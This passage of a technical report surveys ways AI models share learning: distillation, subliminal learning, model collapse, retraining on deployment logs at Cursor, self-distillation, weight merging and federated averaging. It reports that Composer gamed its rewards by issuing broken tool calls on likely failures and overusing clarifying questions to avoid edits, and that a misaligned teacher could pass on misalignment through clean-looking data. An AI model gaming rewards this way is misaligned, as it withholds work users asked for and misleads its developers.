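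Part of the signal is in how often the numbers occur. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched them in frequency, and the Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. They also observed subliminal learning in on-policy distillation, where the student writes all the text and only the teacher's probabilities can carry the preference, so filtering the text can't remove it.

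Copies of one model meet the condition under which the effect is strongest, as do new versions that a company trains from the same base. Because the data needn't mention the trait, Kitkana and Arora warn that a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment through data with no harmful content. Most of the experiments concern simple preferences, though, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as apparently brittle. It isn't a practical way to share a fix for a library, but it could spread unwanted habits among related models without their developer noticing.

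### Model collapse and iterated learning

If each student model becomes the teacher of the next for many generations without fresh data, quality can decline. This is called model collapse, and rare material disappears first. Suppose a phrase occurs on average once in 50,000 passages, and each model learns only from 50,000 passages that the previous one wrote. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training text perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the first set of passages omits the phrase, and an 84% chance that the phrase disappears within ten generations, after which no later model can recover it.

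Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is in practice. Developers normally keep the old human text, add to it and filter out bad samples, rather than starting again from the last model's output. A 2025 review by Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of the term. DeepSeek-R1's student models improved greatly by training on its text, although that was a single generation with a much stronger teacher.

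Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, treat training one model on another's outputs as a case of iterated learning, in which each generation learns a language from the one before. In experiments with people, languages passed down this way become simpler and easier to learn. They stay expressive if the participants also have to communicate with them, but otherwise they degenerate.

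Guo and colleagues ran ten generations of training with two language models of about 7 billion weights. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them, so damage could pass between generations only through the text. The researchers measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, as two sentences about one person giving something to another usually do. This score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Iterated learning predicts the early rise, whereas a steady loss of information would produce only a decline. The pattern also appeared when the first texts were already perfectly regular.

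The structure lasted when a filter kept the 70% of passages that scored best on tests of whether a reader could answer questions about them, summarise them and find them consistent. Keeping a random 70% didn't prevent the later decline. The models in this experiment are small and old, and they received no new human text, so the experiment can't show how close today's developers are to model collapse. It does support the point from Henrich's fishhook model that a group's skill depends on picking good examples to copy. Developers who keep only a model's verified solutions apply the same kind of selection.

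### Distillation across company borders

Distillation needs only a model's written answers, so anyone who can use a model can try to distil it. According to Just Security, a law and policy publication, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February 2026 of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs. Sixteen million exchanges is twenty times the number of examples used to train the distilled R1 models, so even a small usable fraction could teach a student model a lot.

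In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, the agencies said that distillation campaigns "form the core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports the agencies' further allegations that the companies had been doing this since at least late 2024, had sent requests by several routes to get around access limits, and had bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies said this violated the American companies' terms of use.

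China rejects the accusation. Its foreign ministry called the claims unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. Its commerce ministry said that the claims had no legal basis, that distillation is a neutral technique American companies also use, and that China would respond to any measures against its companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, Beijing had itself accused US AI firms of training models on Chinese examples (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*). Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. But the owners of those models publish the weights for others to use, so this is hardly taking knowledge against their wishes.

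Evidence about particular models is thinner. When US officials accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to make its Kimi K3, researchers replied that there was no evidence for it, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The most useful outside evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese rivals (AsiaOne, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*). The practice therefore seems well established, but how much it has contributed to China's progress is unclear.

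Distillation could help a company catch up without limiting how far it can go. Pure imitation aims only to match the teacher, but a developer can combine several teachers and then improve the student by other means. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took the opposite view, saying that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us".

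## Retraining a model on what its deployed copies did

A developer can also train a model on records of its own instances at work. Many companies already have such records because deployed systems accumulate logs and documents, as Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* notes. If the developer releases the retrained model, all its instances get whatever it learned at the same time, without having to search for it or read it.

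### From session log to release

The first agent's discovery about the library would have to pass through six stages.

1. The coding tool saves the session, including the three wrong guesses, the one-line fix and what the user did next.
2. A filter removes duplicates, faulty records and sessions that customers' contracts keep out of training.
3. The developer turns the remaining sessions into a training signal. This can be a reward, a number for how well the session went, or a demonstration, a good solution for the model to learn from.
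4. Training adjusts the weights.
5. The developer runs regression tests, which check whether the new checkpoint has become worse at anything.
6. If it passes, the servers load it in place of the old one.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most language model providers release a new version only every few months. Suppose three thousand instances hit the library fault every day and lose forty minutes each. With a release every three months, they could waste 180,000 hours before the fix arrives. With a release every five hours, they would waste about 400, if one pass through the loop is enough to teach the fix.

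### Cursor's short loops

Cursor makes a code editor with AI built in. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. When Jackson and colleagues described the system, it was handling over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

They train Tab by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earned a high reward more likely. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the user would accept with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

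0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The Tab model that came out of this training made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives about 1.01, so users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. Most of the gain came from leaving out suggestions that people didn't want.

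Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer jobs. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe its retraining cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They collect billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, convert users' responses into rewards, update all the weights and run tests, including a benchmark built from their own engineers' coding sessions. The cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, and the company gives no margins of error.

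Live sessions supply only part of Composer's training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, where the model can attempt the same problem several times. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions is much harder, so Jackson and colleagues also wanted real users.

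It is less clear whether any developer of a leading general-purpose model does this. *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), from the Tesla accessories seller BASENOR, reports that Elon Musk confirmed weekly upgrades to xAI's Grok 4.20 in March 2026 and asked users for feedback. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle in which the company deploys the model, collects feedback, learns from it and validates the changes. Neither account establishes that the weights changed each week, since an upgrade can consist of new instructions or tools. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has since bought Cursor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company trained Grok 4.5, released in July, alongside Cursor, and Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* mentions that it used Cursor's coding data. Cursor's data has therefore reached a large general model, but through an ordinary release, as far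 as these reports show.

### How Composer gamed its rewards

A reward is a proxy for what users want, and a model learns during training to exploit any gap between the two. Jackson and colleagues found two such gaps in Composer.

Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls. At first, the filter threw out every session with an invalid call. If success earned 1 and failure earned −1, a task with a 30% chance of success would be worth −0.4 on average, while a discarded session would count as 0. Composer therefore learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by keeping those sessions and counting them as failures.

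Another part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, so the rate of editing would have kept falling. The developers noticed the change in their monitoring data and rewrote the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such gaming is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want their work done and each attempt becomes a bug report. That holds for failures that users notice and the developer measures. But a clarifying question looks reasonable to the user who gets it, and the problem became visible only in a chart of editing rates. With a five-hour training loop, a bad habit also reaches all users within hours.

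### Particular discoveries and average behaviour

Reinforcement learning from logs is a poor way to pass on a single fact. Its basic form gives every token in a session the same reward. If the first agent's session succeeds, training reinforces the three wrong guesses as well as the correct diagnosis that followed. Training can only tell them apart by comparing many sessions, because wrong guesses also appear in sessions that fail.

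One session also counts for very little. If a cycle uses two billion tokens, the 200,000-token library session makes up one ten-thousandth of the data. A fault that thousands of instances meet and solve could still affect the retrained model, but a discovery by only one instance would probably be averaged out. The figures Cursor has published for both systems measure average behaviour, so they can't show whether anything a single instance found reached the others.

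Habits do add up across sessions, such as looking in a library's source code sooner when the last batch goes missing. These habits would help with faults no instance has met before, and they are the kind of learning Dwarkesh Patel argues notes can't replace.

Developers have more targeted ways to pass on a lesson. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one for correcting a single mistake in a long session, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The model recovers and makes hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint where the mistake occurred, listing the available tools, and computes how it changes the model's probabilities for its next tokens. It then trains the model, for that turn only, to move towards those probabilities when the hint is absent. A hint that the library drops its last batch could work the same way,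 although somebody has to write it and decide where to insert it.

A developer can also turn a discovery into a training problem. AI Engineer's notes on a talk about Composer describe a slower outer loop in which user feedback leads to new tests and harder training problems. One task in Cursor's benchmark resembles the library fault. A program reports failure although its second and third attempts succeeded, and the server logs contain unrelated, misleading warnings. The cause is a bug in the build tool esbuild (version 0.20.2) that leaves the error from an earlier attempt in place. Cursor uses this task for testing, but training on a similar one would give a rare discovery many more chances to affect the weights.

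The developer may not need to retrain the model to update isolated facts. NEC Labs America's *Updating What AI Knows Without Breaking What It Already Knows* (2026) presents RILKE, a method for making targeted changes to a model's knowledge, and reports that the method stays accurate across 1,000 edits and preserves general reasoning.

Lessons stored in a model's weights also depend on that particular network. Composer 2.5 starts from the same open checkpoint as Composer 2, and developers can sometimes transfer weight changes between versions of a network. But Cursor and SpaceXAI are also training a much larger model from scratch. Anything that model keeps of Composer's experience will have to come from saved sessions or Composer's outputs.

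### Noise and stale data

User feedback is noisy. People reject good suggestions because they have changed their minds, and keep bad edits because they haven't noticed the fault. A company needs about 420,000 suggestions from each version of a model to distinguish an acceptance rate of 30.0% from one of 30.3% with reasonable confidence. If one in ten Tab requests led to a suggestion, Cursor would collect enough in half an hour. A company whose users see 10,000 suggestions a day would need twelve weeks.

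The data must also be fresh. Reinforcement learning of this kind estimates the direction in which to move the weights from

∇J = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)]

where J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the suggestion, R is its reward and π is the probability that the model makes it. The average E runs over suggestions from the model in training, so the data has to be on-policy. After an update, the old records describe a model that no longer exists. Suppose an early version suggests too many comments and users reject them. One update may correct this, but further training on the same records would go on suppressing comments after the problem had gone. Cursor therefore has to release each new checkpoint to get valid data for the next.

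Longer tasks will slow this down. Jackson and colleagues get most feedback on Composer within an hour of an edit, but they expect future agents to work in the background and hear from users only every few hours. Each user response would then be more informative, since the user would be judging finished work.

### Why new data erases old behaviour

Even clean, fresh feedback can damage old abilities. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study this in a model with only two kinds of output, old and new. The model produces old behaviour with probability β and new behaviour with probability 1 − β. When the two kinds never overlap, training only on new examples minimises

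log(1 / (1 − β)) + a term for how well the model has learned the new behaviour

The logarithm falls from 0.69 when β is 0.5 to 0.11 when β is 0.1, and reaches zero when β is zero. Dropping more of the old behaviour therefore always improves the training score, even if the model had learned that behaviour perfectly. Replay changes this by mixing old examples into the new data. If 20% of the examples are old, the best value of β is 0.2.

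On-policy training towards a target that includes a share α of old behaviour instead minimises

β log(β / α) + (1 − β) log((1 − β) / (1 − α))

plus similar terms for each behaviour. This is lowest when β equals α, so the old behaviour survives. The result depends on a target that already contains the old behaviour, however, and a reward for new tasks doesn't automatically supply one. The model also has no prompts, whereas a real network can learn to behave differently when asked about different things. It explains why forgetting is the natural outcome of training on new examples alone, but it can't predict how much a real system will forget.

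### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Demonstrations carry more detail than rewards, but supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to learn from them, trains the model on text it didn't write. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to use demonstrations on-policy. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), is a form of the on-policy distillation described earlier. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student, and it reads a demonstration of how to solve the problem before scoring the student's unaided attempt.

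The method relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its context. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights chose the right tool for 42% of requests without a demonstration and for all of them with one. The researchers read 50 of its explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them, so the model was doing more than copying. With the demonstration, its outputs also stayed closer to its normal ones than a fine-tuned model's did (a distance of 0.68 compared with 1.26, where zero means no difference).

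They also taught the model new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training. Indirect questions asked for something that followed from the articles, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
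| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, right article in context | 91% | 100% |

This is direct evidence that training can put particular facts into the weights in a form the model can reason with. It also shows that a model may learn little from the raw text, so training on unprocessed logs may not work well. An instance that had the right article to read still did slightly better than any of the trained models.

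A model trained with SDFT on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn kept its earlier skills as it learned new ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined soon after training moved on to the next. After ordinary fine-tuning on medical answers that contained no reasoning, the accuracy of an Olmo model that reasons at length fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its responses became 29% shorter. SDFT instead raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7% and made its responses 9% shorter.

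SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and takes four times as long. It did worse than fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, which learned too little from the demonstrations, but four points better at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. Students sometimes wrote "Based on the text..." when they had no text, because the teacher used that phrase. Training still caused some forgetting. The experiments used expert demonstrations, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from user conversations to future work.

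### Forgetting over a longer sequence

Logs contain many error messages but few expert demonstrations, so *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, SDPO, that learns from the errors. The model attempts a problem, then rereads its attempt alongside the error message or a successful attempt. The changes in the probabilities it assigns to its original attempt show where it went wrong. A failed test that shows the missing batch is an example of such feedback. On programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that makes several attempts at each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

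Wang, Zhao and colleagues (July 2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested whether these gains last by training models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, one after another. SDPO learned faster at first, reaching 56.4% on competition mathematics, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, barely above its starting score of 32.7%, and its tool-use score was down to 9.9%. In a version of SDPO whose teacher followed the student more quickly, performance collapsed during the third stage and stayed near zero. GRPO finished above its starting point in every category.

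Scores fell more on some tasks closer to the training data than on the least similar ones. Mathematics training with SDPO lowered scores on graduate-level science questions from 62.9% to 58.7% and on logic puzzles from 81.6% to 74.5%, while GRPO left both almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues suggest that these tasks were similar enough to mathematics for the training to affect them, but too different to benefit. A developer who tests only the skills closest to the new data could miss these losses.

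They attribute this to SDPO changing the model more than the task requires. GRPO rewards all correct answers equally, but SDPO's teacher has seen one solution and also favours its wording and layout. The student copies these quirks, and updating the teacher from the student then strengthens them. After mathematics training, the average score was 71.8% with a teacher held fixed between periodic updates, compared with 65.3% with a fast-updating one. Averaging the new weights with the old ones also recovered some lost ability, but lost some of the gain in mathematics.

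The two sets of results are compatible, since self-distillation may well cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning and more than GRPO. Shenfeld and colleagues compared SDFT with supervised fine-tuning, while Wang and colleagues compared SDPO, a related method, with GRPO. Neither experiment compared SDFT with GRPO over a long sequence, and the theory doesn't settle the question either. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that SDFT keeps old behaviour in their two-part model if the demonstrations have enough influence, but Wang and colleagues prove that a teacher with extra information generally moves a model further than a reward alone would.

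A practical drawback of GRPO for learning from deployment is that it needs several attempts at the same problem, and a live session provides only one. A developer who wants GRPO's protection against forgetting has to recreate the user's problem as a simulation, which takes time and may leave out whatever made the real problem hard.

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that learns from single live attempts. It trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, and loads each new version while the model is in use. They tested it on a Qwen model with 8 billion weights in 100 conversations. Another model tried to talk the Qwen model into breaking its rules, and changed tactics as the defence improved. The untrained model kept to the rules 27.2% of the time, and giving it examples from earlier conversations didn't help (24.1%). Training with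 SDPO raised the figure to 75.2%, and the model lost only 4.2 percentage points on conversations of the kind it had already seen. But all 100 conversations were versions of one task, so the experiment couldn't detect the damage to neighbouring skills that Wang and colleagues found.

Each conversation happened only once, so Fallah and colleagues reused its record for several updates. With a simpler form of reinforcement learning, performance improved as they raised the maximum age of the records from one update to 25, but at 50 the records were too old and the model collapsed. SDPO could use records up to 50 updates old.

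## Merging separately trained weights

Retraining on logs works only if the developer can collect everyone's sessions in one place, whereas merging needs only the finished weights. Suppose, as before, that one copy of a model trains for a week on medical papers and another on court rulings. Anyone who has both checkpoints and the base model they started from can combine them with simple arithmetic and no further training. The result is one model, the same size as each original, that ideally has some knowledge of both medicine and law. Unlike the averaging within a training run, merging happens only once, after each copy has finished training.

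### Task vectors

Call the base model's weights θ₀ and the weights of copy i after its training θᵢ. The task vector is the difference between them:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

It contains one number for every weight in the model. Task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds the task vectors of N copies to the base model:

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N)

The number λ scales the changes. If λ is 1/N, the result is the plain average of the N copies' weights. Subtracting a task vector can make a model lose an ability.

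Suppose the base model has only two weights, (1, 2). Copy A's training changes them by (+0.4, +0.6) and copy B's by (+0.6, −0.5), so the average change is (+0.5, +0.05). The first weight rises in both copies and in the merged model. The changes to the second weight almost cancel, leaving it at 2.05 in the merged model, close to its base value and far from its value in either copy. If A's medical skill depends on that weight being about 2.6, and B's legal skill on it being about 1.5, the merged model may lose both. Raising λ to 1 doesn't help, because the second weight is still only 2.1, while the first reaches 2.0, higher than in either copy.

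*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu et al., 2024) describes two methods meant to reduce this interference. One of them, TIES, has three steps.

1. Set the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, since they are mostly noise.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes. The sign of the total decides whether the merged model will raise or lower that weight.
3. Average only the changes that have the chosen sign, multiply by λ and add the result to the base model.

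In the example, the second weight's changes add up to +0.1, so TIES keeps A's +0.6 and drops B's −0.5. With λ at 1, the merged weights are (1.5, 2.6). A's medical skill now has a good chance of surviving, but B's legal skill may be weakened. TIES settles the conflict by the size of the changes, which is a poor guide to their usefulness.

DARE drops a random share p of the changes in each task vector and divides the rest by 1 − p, so that the expected total stays the same. With p at 0.9, each remaining change becomes ten times as large, but when two copies are merged, only about 5% of the weights that either copy still changes are changed by both. This works only if a random tenth of the changes is enough to preserve a skill. The common variant DARE-TIES applies TIES to the changes that DARE leaves.

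### Why the copies need a common start

Averaging two good models can produce a bad one. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain this by looking at the straight line between two sets of weights:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂

As α goes from 0 to 1, the weights move from the first model to the second. If L is the prediction error, the loss barrier is

max L(θ(α)) − max(L(θ₁), L(θ₂))

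where the first maximum covers every point on the line. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is close to zero. Their average is then about as good as the worse of the two, or better. Song and Zheng also give a limit on the damage:

L(average) ≤ ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)) + (c / 8)|θ₁ − θ₂|²

The possible damage from merging two models grows with the greatest curvature of the error surface and with the square of the distance between their weights, so halving the distance cuts it to a quarter. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so copies of one base model tend to stay close enough to merge.

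Models that start from different random weights are usually much further apart than models that share a starting point, and their units also come in different orders. For example, a tiny network might have two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input by its weight and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The network then adds the two outputs. With weights of (1, −1), it computes the absolute value of any number, because the first unit handles positive numbers and the second handles negative ones. With weights of (−1, 1), it does the same with the units swapped. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (0, 0), which makes the network output zero for every input.

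The n units in a layer can be arranged in n! orders without changing what the network computes, and a network trained from random weights ends up with one of these orders by chance. Copies of one base model inherit the same order. For models without a common start, engineers can search for the reordering that best matches one model's units to the other's, then average the weights. The units' typical activity may still differ enough afterward to need correction, and if the models solve a task using fundamentally different features, the averaged model still performs worse than the originals.

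A company can merge two fine-tuned copies of this year's model, but it can't simply add their task vectors to a successor trained from scratch.

### Eight experts with separate tasks

The largest models in the merging experiments discussed here are from Google's 2023 PaLM 2 family. Yadav and colleagues trained separate copies, which they call experts, on eight kinds of task, such as summarisation, sentiment analysis and multiple-choice questions. They merged two to eight experts at a time, using four methods (plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES) and four model sizes, 384 merges in all. Some experts started from the raw pretrained model and others from a version already trained to follow instructions. For comparison, the researchers trained a multitask model on all the experts' data.

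On the experts' own tasks, a score of 1 means that the merged model did as well as the expert for that task. On four kinds of task that no expert had trained on, 1 means that it did as well as the base model. These are the scores for task arithmetic with eight experts:

| Weights | Own tasks, raw base | Own tasks, instruction-tuned base | Unseen tasks, instruction-tuned base | Multitask model on the same unseen tasks |
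|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.39 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 8 billion | 0.42 | 0.88 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| 24 billion | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 64 billion | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 1.05 |

Large, instruction-tuned models merged best. At 64 billion weights, all four merging methods scored 0.93 on the experts' own tasks, so plain averaging did as well as the more elaborate methods. The multitask model scored 0.99, but training it requires the data from all the experts' tasks.

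The score of 0.93 probably overstates how much expertise survived the merge. An instruction-tuned model can already do many of these tasks reasonably well, and it keeps that ability even if the task vectors cancel. The raw models started with less of this ability, and their merged scores were much lower.

Yadav and colleagues highlight that merged models can outperform multitask-trained models on unseen tasks. In the table, this happens only at 64 billion weights, where the merged model scored 1.09 and the multitask model scored 1.05. The multitask model did better at the two smallest sizes and equally well at 24 billion.

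### Twelve checkpoints from the internet

The PaLM 2 experts were each trained for a separate kind of task. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested merging models that had not been divided up this way. They took four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, and downloaded twelve fine-tuned versions of each. The twelve for the smallest Llama include one trained for safety, one with its refusals removed and one that evaluates offers from the television show Shark Tank. They merged random selections of two to twelve versions, using six methods, and tested the results on sixteen general benchmarks.

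The base models answered 55.3% of the questions correctly on average. The table shows how far the merged models were above or below that, in percentage points:

| Method | Two checkpoints | Twelve checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | +1.07 |

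Model Stock moves the base model part of the way towards the average of the checkpoints, and moves it further if their changes point in similar directions. The last three methods look for the main directions in the task vectors and rescale or realign them. Subspace Boosting did well with twelve checkpoints but badly with two. Only plain task arithmetic beat the base model in every selection of six or more checkpoints, though with pairs it did so only about half the time.

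Merging twelve models gained only one point, but the typical checkpoint was 1.1 points worse than its base model. Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best single checkpoint for three of the four base models. That comparison is hard to trust because, in the same results, up to three-quarters of a base model's single checkpoints beat the one labelled best.

The twelve task vectors for each model were nearly at right angles, with some pairs slightly opposed. Hitit and colleagues averaged the vectors in task arithmetic, so most of the changes cancelled or shrank, and the merged model stayed close to the base. When they added the vectors without dividing by their number, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose. They suspect that TIES does poorly here because it removes the small and opposing changes that would otherwise cancel, so the large changes that remain add up and move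 the model too far from the base. They had to set λ to 0.1 to keep TIES from damaging the model, which also limited how much it could improve the model.

The two studies mostly measured different things, so their results sound contradictory. Yadav and colleagues checked whether a merged model could still do the tasks its experts had been trained for. Hitit and colleagues merged checkpoints that overlapped or conflicted, then checked whether the merged model was generally better than the base model. Where the measurements are roughly comparable, the results are similar. Merging eight PaLM 2 experts with 8 billion weights produced a model 3% better than its base on unseen tasks, and the average gain from merging twelve Llama or Qwen checkpoints works out at 1.8%.

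A further experiment by Hitit and colleagues supports this reading. They merged three mathematics and three medical versions of a Qwen model, and compared the result with a merge of only the mathematics versions and a merge of only the medical ones. With task arithmetic and TIES, the six-way merge did about as well in each field as the merge made for that field. Separate specialities therefore interfere little with each other, although the comparison doesn't measure how much each expert lost in the first merge.

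### Grafting an update from an earlier checkpoint

A task vector doesn't have to come from the exact model that receives it. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan, 2026) presents grafting, a method that uses this to teach a finished model something new while limiting catastrophic forgetting. Grafting trains an earlier checkpoint of the same model, called the donor.

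1. Fine-tune the donor on the new data.
2. Subtract the donor's original weights from its new ones.
3. If the new data is very unlike what the finished model normally handles, remove the small part of this update that would disturb its old behaviour most.
4. Multiply what is left by λ, between 0 and 1, and add it to the finished model.

As a formula, with M for the optional third step:

θ = θ_finished + λ M(θ_trained donor − θ_donor)

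Wu and colleagues explain the advantage of an earlier checkpoint with a model that has two parts, one for an old skill and one for the new skill. A gate sends a share ε of each new-skill input through the old-skill part, so training on the new skill changes the old-skill and new-skill parts in the ratio ε / (1 − ε). Late training focuses on the old skill and raises ε. If ε is 0.4 in the finished model, the ratio is 0.67. If it is 0.1 in the earlier checkpoint, the ratio is only 0.11, so that checkpoint's update affects the old skill much less.

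They tested the choice of donor on OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights whose developers published intermediate checkpoints. Each stage of training after pretraining made the model a worse donor. The best donors were checkpoints from before the end of pretraining, but earlier checkpoints weren't consistently better. A very early checkpoint's weights may differ too much from the finished model's to combine well with them.

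The main experiments used Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights. For the smaller model, the researchers collected 1,533 worked solutions to mathematics problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts. After training, they tested it on similar problems and on three mathematics competitions. Grafting did better on both than ordinary fine-tuning or self-distillation. When the model instead learned from its own verified solutions, grafting and fine-tuning did about equally well on the hard problems, but grafting scored about eight points higher on the competitions. With the 8-billion-weight model, grafting took about a tenth of the training time of self-distillation, because the model didn't have to write new attempts at every step.

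Grafting can also add facts. Wu and colleagues invented 1,125 facts about fictional entities and wrote each as a question and answer in eight wordings. The 1.7-billion-weight model originally answered almost none of the questions. After grafting, with only 0.1% of the update's directions removed, it answered 99.5% correctly in wordings it hadn't seen, and its competition scores stayed at or above their original level. Fine-tuning taught the facts equally well but lowered the competition scores. Self-distillation preserved the scores but taught fewer facts.

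These are strong results for small models. However, the researchers tested old abilities only on mathematics competitions, so they could have missed damage to coding or to refusals of dangerous requests. For every method, they tried nine learning rates, up to five passes through the data and a range of values for λ, then compared the methods at their best settings. This makes the comparison fair, but a developer would have to repeat the search for each new update. Each graft added a single update to a single model, so the experiments don't show whether one model can combine grafts from many copies.

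### Thousands of updated copies

The largest merge in these experiments combined twelve checkpoints. Suppose a developer instead wanted to merge separately trained weights from all three thousand coding agents. Each copy of a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, so the full set would take up six petabytes. A large company could store that much, but the arithmetic of merging is a bigger problem.

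Split each copy's task vector into a part s that all the copies share, such as a habit of checking a library's source code early, and a part eᵢ for what only that copy learned. The average is

s + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₃₀₀₀) / 3000

Merging keeps the shared habit at full strength. It reduces a discovery by one agent, such as the cause of the missing batch, to one three-thousandth of its original strength, which is almost certainly too weak to affect what the merged model writes.

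Adding the task vectors instead would keep the discovery at full strength but make the shared habit three thousand times too strong. Even without a shared part, the sum of three thousand updates of equal length at right angles to one another is 55 times as long as any one of them. The disturbance to old behaviour grows roughly with the square of that length, so the sum would cause about three thousand times as much disturbance as one update. No single value of λ solves both problems. Merging in stages doesn't help either, because averaging equal-sized groups and then averaging the results gives the same weights as averaging everything at once.

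TIES would usually discard the discovery too, since one copy would rarely determine the sign of a weight when merged with 2,999 others. The shared part may also be smaller than it seems, because two agents that learned the same lesson separately might not have changed the same weights in the same way. The checkpoints that Hitit and colleagues downloaded had overlapping purposes, yet their task vectors were nearly at right angles.

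Merging thousands of copies without testing them first would therefore lose nearly all individual discoveries, as reinforcement learning from logs probably does. A developer could do better by testing the copies and merging a handful that had learned different, useful things, or by training one expert for each field on the sessions of many agents. The PaLM 2 results suggest that about eight such experts can share one large model with modest losses. But the weights aren't labeled, so someone still has to find the one agent in three thousand that diagnosed the fault correctly.

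## Federated learning between parties that keep their data

Unlike merging, federated learning combines models many times during training, while each party keeps its own data. Google researchers developed it for phones, which hold messages and photos that people may not want to upload. It could also suit hospitals that want a shared model but can't pool their patients' records, or companies whose coding agents work on confidential programs.

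### Federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging, the standard algorithm and a relative of DiLoCo. Each round has four steps.

1. A central server picks some of the parties, known as clients, and sends them the current weights, w.
2. Each client k trains its copy on its own nₖ examples, usually for many steps.
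3. Each client sends back its new weights, wₖ.
4. The server averages them, giving more influence to clients with more examples. With n as the total number of examples,

   w ← Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

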